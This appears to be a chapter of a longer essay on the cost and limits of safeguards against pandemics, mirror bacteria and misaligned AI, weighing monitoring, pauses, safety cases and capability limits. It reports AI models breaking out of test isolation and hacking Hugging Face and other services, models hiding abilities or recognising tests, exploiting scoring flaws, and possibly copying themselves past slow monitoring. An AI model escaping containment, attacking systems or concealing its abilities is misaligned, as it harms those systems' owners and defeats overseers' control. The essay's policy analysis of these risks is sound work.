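Vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021, but they came too late to stop COVID from spreading. It took 586 days to develop them and deliver them to a billion people. The American government aims to make a vaccine widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen, but Omicron infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans in its first 100 days. An attacker might also release several pathogens at once, each of which would need its own vaccine.

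Other safeguards could slow the spread of a disease while a vaccine is developed. Suppose a country has 10,000 infections when work on the vaccine begins. If cases double every 20 days, it will have about 900,000 after 130 days. If they double every four days, nearly everybody could be infected before the vaccine is ready.

Prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics would shorten the wait for a vaccine. The 2023 US budget request included them in its $88.2 billion for pandemic protection over five years. In August 2025, however, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA technology had produced some of the first COVID vaccines.

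### Mirror life as a stress test

This set is weak against threats that work differently from any known disease, such as mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, the biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and argued that nobody should make them.

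| Safeguard | Would it work against mirror bacteria? |
|---|---|
| DNA screening | Probably not, since the danger would not come from a listed sequence |
| Sewage sequencing | Not with standard methods, which read only natural DNA |
| Respirators | Probably, because filters trap particles whatever their chemistry |
| Ultraviolet light | Probably indoors, but not in soil or water |
| Vaccines | Doubtful, if the immune system responds weakly |

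The formula 1 − 1/R would also be a poor guide. If the bacteria could live in soil and water, people could catch them without meeting an infected person, so blocking transmission between people would not end the danger. If the bacteria also killed crops, respirators would keep farm workers alive but not save the food supply.

The best protection is therefore not to make mirror bacteria. This fits the third view, that removing a source of ruin is better than building defences against it. Little would be lost, because chemists can study mirror molecules as possible medicines without making a living mirror cell. But a ban would have to last, and governments would need a way to notice if a laboratory broke it.

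### What another COVID would justify

Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for pandemic safeguards that does not depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. One estimate put the cost of COVID to the United States at $16 trillion. A pandemic that bad happens about once a century, so the chance is about 1% a year. Cutting it by 0.2 percentage points is worth

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year.

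The biological part of their bundle costs about $30 billion a year, so it only just passes. The table shows how much each purchase would have to reduce the yearly risk of another COVID to pay for itself.

| Purchase | Cost per year | Break-even cut | Share of the 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole biological part | $30 billion | 0.19 pp | 19% |
| American sewage network | $12.2 billion | 0.08 pp | 8% |
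| Respirators for 10 million workers, replaced every ten years | $0.2 billion | 0.001 pp | 0.1% |

Shulman and Thornley think cutting the risk by 0.2 percentage points "seems easily achievable", but they do not show how the measures would do it. Still, the case for safeguards is stronger than this narrow margin suggests. The $16 trillion estimate of COVID's cost assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. Safeguards can also make a pandemic less severe without preventing it, and halving the cost of every pandemic like COVID would be worth $80 billion a year.

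### What the danger of extinction adds

If a safeguard is worth its cost just for protecting against another pandemic like COVID, any reduction in extinction risk comes at no extra cost. DNA screening, vaccine prototypes and ventilation may well meet this condition. So might a national sewage-monitoring network, if it works well enough.

The risk of a pandemic far deadlier than COVID justifies buying vital workers better protection than N95 masks, which might be enough for another COVID. The case for better respirators doesn't depend on counting future generations. On the second view's pessimistic figures, $2 billion of respirators would be worth the cost if they lowered the decade's risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 320,000.

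The case for other measures, like refuges, depends more on the value of the future. One of Shulman and Thornley's examples is a worldwide sewage-monitoring network that the United States would pay other countries large fees to join. Americans would gain from earlier warnings, but probably not enough to justify paying almost any price for every country's cooperation.

Safeguards meant to prevent extinction must also meet a much higher standard. For example, cutting the illustrative pandemic risk to one in a million a year would take a 300-fold reduction. If screening, detection, respirators, clean air and vaccines each halved the risk independently, it would fall only 32-fold, to about 1 in 107,000 a year. To reach the target, each would have to remove about 68% of the risk that the others left. Nobody has shown that they can, and they might fail together if an attacker planned around them.

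Even so, these protections together may reduce the risk of extinction by more than the 1% that Millett and Snyder-Beattie expected from better health systems. Filters and clean air do not depend on knowing which pathogen is coming, so they would be harder for an attacker to defeat than medicine.

### Research that adds risk, and protection that fades

Some research meant to prevent pandemics could make them more likely. Scientists look for viruses that could cause a pandemic, hoping to stop them from spreading to people. Gopal and colleagues accept that this work might prevent one or more natural pandemics, but it would put dangerous viruses in more laboratories, and publishing the results could help thousands of people misuse them.

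Laboratory accidents alone could cancel the benefit. American laboratories in the programme with the strictest rules on dangerous pathogens have an accidental infection rate of about 0.25% per laboratory per year. In other high-containment laboratories with federal health funding, the rate is 1.6%. A hundred laboratories would therefore have a 22% chance of at least one infection each year at the lower rate and 80% at the higher. Most such infections do not start an outbreak, but Gopal and colleagues estimate that a single case of an extremely contagious disease would have a 50% to 99% chance of starting one.

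This resembles the dilemma over asteroid deflection, but much of the protection against pandemics avoids it. Engineers can improve respirators, lamps and sewage sequencing without finding or making a more dangerous virus. Vaccine research is harder to separate from such work, so it needs stricter oversight.

Preparation also tends to weaken after an emergency. The Independent Panel (2023), an international group that reviewed the COVID response, warned of "the loss of political attention" to reform while the pandemic was still recent. A stockpile can expire, a monitoring contract can end, and a list of vital workers soon goes out of date. Gopal and colleagues suggest selling older equipment before it expires and replacing it with new stock, which also tests whether deliveries work. Political support for lamps in schools and offices is easier to maintain because people benefit from them every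 winter.

### Pandemic preparation as protection against AI

In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that AI makes pandemics more likely because, like a tutor, it can help people solve practical problems in the laboratory better than a manual can. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Tabarrok says nobody knows whether the researchers intended to make weapons, but some had evaded access controls and hidden sensitive parts of their work. A company's safeguards also cannot control models that anyone can download and run.

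AI could speed up the search for vaccines too, but that helps only if institutions can test, manufacture and deliver them quickly. Tabarrok does not expect politicians to act that quickly, so he wants resources in place before a crisis. The proposals include sewage monitoring, libraries of partly developed vaccines, betting markets on future outbreaks, and a pandemic trust fund. Governments would also plan "human challenge" trials in advance, in which volunteers agree to be infected so that researchers can test a vaccine sooner.

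Tabarrok says that none of this is very expensive or needs much continued investment. That is plausible for vaccine libraries and trial plans, but a national sewage-monitoring network on the scale Shulman and Thornley describe would need billions of dollars a year. A trust fund could protect that money from annual budget disputes.

These measures would help whether a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen or a misaligned system released one itself. In the earlier example of an AI system with five equally likely ways to kill everyone, halving the danger from disease would reduce the AI risk by at most a tenth.

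## Misaligned AI: safeguards or a halt

Most safeguards against asteroids and pandemics cost only money. Safeguards against misaligned AI may also deprive people of AI's benefits, because the danger comes from a product they want. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman point out in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. A safeguard that delays AI could therefore lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and a company that adopts it alone may lose customers to its rivals.

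A capable AI system might also defeat a safeguard by looking for its weaknesses, which a virus cannot do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked four other services too. OpenAI had reduced the models' own safeguards for the test, so the incident reveals little about how its public models behave. But the controls around the test were still supposed to contain the models being tested.

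Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI is what AI systems can bring about at time t, and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed scale, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a number. But it shows why progress in safety research may not be enough, since the gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control.

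### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think control cannot keep up. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that no available safeguard would work against a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly every mental task. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the goals from the numbers.
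2. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so the system will probably end up with goals its developers did not intend.
3. A superintelligence could pursue almost any of those goals better if it had more resources and people could not interfere.
4. It could defeat any human attempt to stop it.
5. Developers can practise only on weaker systems, so their methods must work the first time on one strong enough to win.

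Yudkowsky and Soares compare making AI safe with launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and defending a computer against hackers. Engineers can't repair a probe after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and a hacker needs to find only one weakness. They think AI safety combines all these difficulties, and that AI engineers understand their machines much less well than engineers in the other three fields understand theirs.

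They therefore want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. It would supervise large collections of AI chips, perhaps anything more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and ban research into more efficient AI methods. Countries would have to be willing to use force to uphold it, even by destroying a data centre.

Gowers used to object that AI would need to want something before it could want to kill us, but now considers this a first reaction that people who have studied the question answered long ago. Sienicki and Sienicki answer that more resources and continued operation can help a system finish a task even if it has no hostility or feelings. They add that this doesn't mean every capable system will seek power, so the third step could still fail.

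The book's certainty is harder to defend than its policy. If each of the argument's five steps has a 90% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 59% chance of being right. At 50% each, it has a 3% chance. Neither figure is close to certainty, but many people would stop a project that had a 3% chance of killing everyone.

Some people inside the industry agree that nobody has a solution. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

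### Safeguards that tighten as AI improves

The leading AI developers say they will add protection as their models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments that recur in these developers' safety policies. One is to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protection against it is ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds for dangerous abilities, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems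 and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The best argument for this approach is that researchers learn how AI fails by studying real systems. Each generation provides evidence about the next that they could not get if development stopped. Matching safeguards to a system's abilities also avoids giving up benefits before the danger is serious. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the benefits are too great for a permanent halt to be desirable.

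Developers now accept that safeguards may need more time. Smith reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow down together so that risk prevention could catch up, and that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Amodei was worried about the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that AI will soon improve itself without human help. If it does, developers could have much less time between one threshold and the next.

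The approach works only if developers detect a dangerous ability before it does serious harm. A system that concealed its abilities might pass the tests. The companies also largely police themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and a committee of the board oversees the process, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendations.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both camps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt inventions far more slowly than researchers produce them. They also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people let it control. They argue that a company would not let a system run its factories after it had misunderstood simpler instructions.

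Narayanan and Kapoor consider misaligned superintelligence a speculative danger and think nobody can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from many sources. They would put defences close to the likely targets, such as email filters against AI-written scams and DNA screening against AI-assisted bioweapons. They would also protect whistleblowers and require companies to report accidents. They think restricting AI to a few trusted companies would make society more fragile, because it would depend heavily on those companies and their systems.

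These measures would help even if forecasts of superintelligence are wrong. They would also help against deliberate misuse of AI, which alignment alone would not prevent. OpenAI now recommends some of them, including giving advanced AI to people who defend computer networks while they still have an advantage over attackers.

But slow adoption protects people from an AI system only until it is adopted, and only if it can do no harm before then. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models did harm during the kind of testing meant to reveal dangers before deployment. Resilience would also do little against a system that had already taken control and could search for survivors.

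### The Compton constant

None of these positions sets an acceptable level of risk. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant" before building advanced AI, meaning the probability that people will lose control of it. Tegmark put the probability above 90% if companies race to build AI that matches people at most tasks.

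The name refers to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues set out this argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

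The number came later, in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. (The Guardian's 2025 article about Tegmark's proposal gives one in three million.) Bethe insisted in 1976 that ignition had been impossible, not just improbable. The physicists had compared energy gained with energy lost, which does not yield a probability, so Compton's figure may not have come from a calculation.

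The story still illustrates two useful rules, choosing a limit in advance and cancelling the project if the risk exceeds it. But a limit of three in a million is not especially strict, since it amounts to about 25,000 expected deaths with today's population. It is, though, about a thousand times lower than the 0.28% risk that is acceptable in one case of Growiec and Prettner's model.

Tegmark's calculation has much weaker foundations than Bethe's. The paper measured how well weaker AI systems supervised stronger ones in four games, then extrapolated. When the stronger system's advantage matched that of a chess player who wins about ten points for every one lost, supervision succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and 9% to 14% of the time in the others. These results are good evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows, but they cannot establish a 90% chance of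 losing control of the world, because nobody knows how closely the games resemble a real contest for control.

### What would show that a system is safe enough

Engineers often estimate a failure rate by running many trials. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so it takes about a million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below three in a million. Developers could run a million tests of whether a model tries to escape, but the result would apply only to situations like the tests.

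A system that can recognise a test creates a bigger problem. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and an aligned model always passes the test.

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance that a model which passed is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 37,000 | 3 in a million |

If misaligned models always pass, the test provides no information. To meet Compton's limit by testing alone, developers would have to catch all but one in 37,000 misaligned models.

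A developer could instead show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. This is easier to establish, though a model might hide some of its abilities, and the argument stops holding as models improve. For a stronger model, the developer would need several independent reasons to expect safety, like the three that supported CERN's safety case for its collider. A reliable way to read a model's goals would be especially valuable because it would not depend on how the model behaved in tests.

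Other industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear engineers can put numbers in theirs because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mostly uses words. It judges strong hidden abilities "unlikely" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and it considers a catastrophe from such misalignment "somewhat likely" to be prevented. If those phrases mean a 10% chance, a 1% chance and a 60% chance of prevention, and all the conditions are necessary, the risk is

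0.1 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

That is more than 100 times Compton's limit of three in a million. The percentages are only an illustration, but they show that a "low risk" can far exceed that limit. The report acknowledges that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### Safeguards that came after the accidents

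A safeguard against extinction must be ready before the danger. OpenAI introduced many of its strictest rules only after something had gone wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models escape a test and hack Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides Astra may be Critical for cybersecurity | It monitors all use of Astra with tools |
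| 18 August | OpenAI announces stronger security rules | It has paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run stays on hold |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its new rules | Frontier training has no live internet access, and models need a review before each wider use |

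OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Yet the September escape came a month after OpenAI announced the stronger rules.

OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also makes safety cases part of the process. Two months earlier, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This moves the burden of proof onto the developer, as Taleb and colleagues recommend for any activity that might cause ruin. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star",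 because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down. Reaching that decision may take much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A response within an hour may contain a clumsy escape, but a capable system could copy itself elsewhere in far less time.

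OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That would let defenses improve as models become more capable. But the defending models might share flaws with the models they monitor, so a single flaw could make several safeguards fail at once.

Defenders of OpenAI's approach can reply that it worked as intended, since accidents that killed nobody led to better safeguards. The last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument counters this reply, because small accidents teach developers how to contain systems they can still defeat, and the lessons may not carry over to a system they can't defeat.

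Outside reviewers have found a similar weakness at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic has not yet built the protection it will need when its models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

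The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic provided far more information for a deeper investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but said the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

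### An agreed limit on capability

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman therefore proposed on 30 November that all leading developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass people. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

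They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability p_i at each of N places, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p_i].

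A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model might give it one in eight, for a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

A limit on perplexity, however, might push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Relying on it more could make matters worse, because reinforcement learning can also teach models to exploit flaws in how developers score them.

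Even with a better measure, the proposal would be incomplete. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to those that didn't. They suggested setting the limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is sensible but leaves open how reliable the monitoring must be. Nobody can judge whether a safeguard is adequate until the proposal includes a maximum probability of catastrophe, or something equivalent.

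### What a delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by one year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction enough to save more than 6 million lives on average.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in extinction risk that would make up for it |
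|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 pp |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 pp |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 pp |

If the risk is more than 10%, as Hubinger estimates, a one-year delay that caused 6 million deaths would need to remove less than a hundredth of the risk to prevent as many expected deaths. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the delay would need to remove about a fifth of it. The table somewhat overstates the harm of delay, because many people who die of disease are old and would gain fewer years if saved than the average victim of extinction would lose. But it also leaves out the economic benefits of AI.

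A long halt is much harder to justify this way. If it lasted a century and caused 6 million extra deaths a year, it would have to cut the risk by more than 7 percentage points to be justified. The AI researchers' median estimate of the entire risk is only 5%, so people who accept that estimate and weigh only these deaths should support a pause but oppose a century-long ban. People who also count future generations would accept a much longer halt. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

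The loss from a halt could also be smaller than these figures suggest, because governments could forbid superintelligence and still allow narrower systems that design drugs or read medical scans. The size of the loss depends on how many cures need more capable AI, which nobody knows. A delay reduces the risk only if people use the time to improve safety or to agree on rules that they would not otherwise have had.

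### If rivals do not stop

Suppose the leading company's AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and a less careful rival's has an 8% chance. If the leader spends a year on safety, its own risk falls to 4%, but the rival may finish first with probability q. The total risk is then

4% × (1 − q) + 8% × q = 4% + 4q%.

The pause makes humanity safer only if q is below 25%. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that only the first such system matters. If everybody pauses, q does not rise and the pause keeps its full benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the example, because they expect any superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it. If they are right, a company loses nothing by letting its rival go first, and every government has a selfish reason to sign a treaty.

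A national ban would not bind foreign rivals. In September 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill that would punish work on superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison. Smith mentions the bill but argues that China must also come to fear the technology. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail.

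Supporters of a halt answer that inspectors could monitor chips instead of people. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to make, and hard to hide when running together. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for avoiding superintelligence, would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI. Chips could provide cryptographic proof of how developers used them.

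Such a limit would weaken as researchers found ways to do more with fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a limit set at a thousandth of today's requirement would last about ten years. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well, though that would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

A halt also needs preparation, because governments cannot count the world's AI chips, train inspectors and negotiate penalties in the time between a warning and a disaster. They could start all three now without deciding whether to stop AI development. They could also agree in advance what evidence would require everyone to stop. Without these preparations, a company that discovers a serious danger can halt only its own work.
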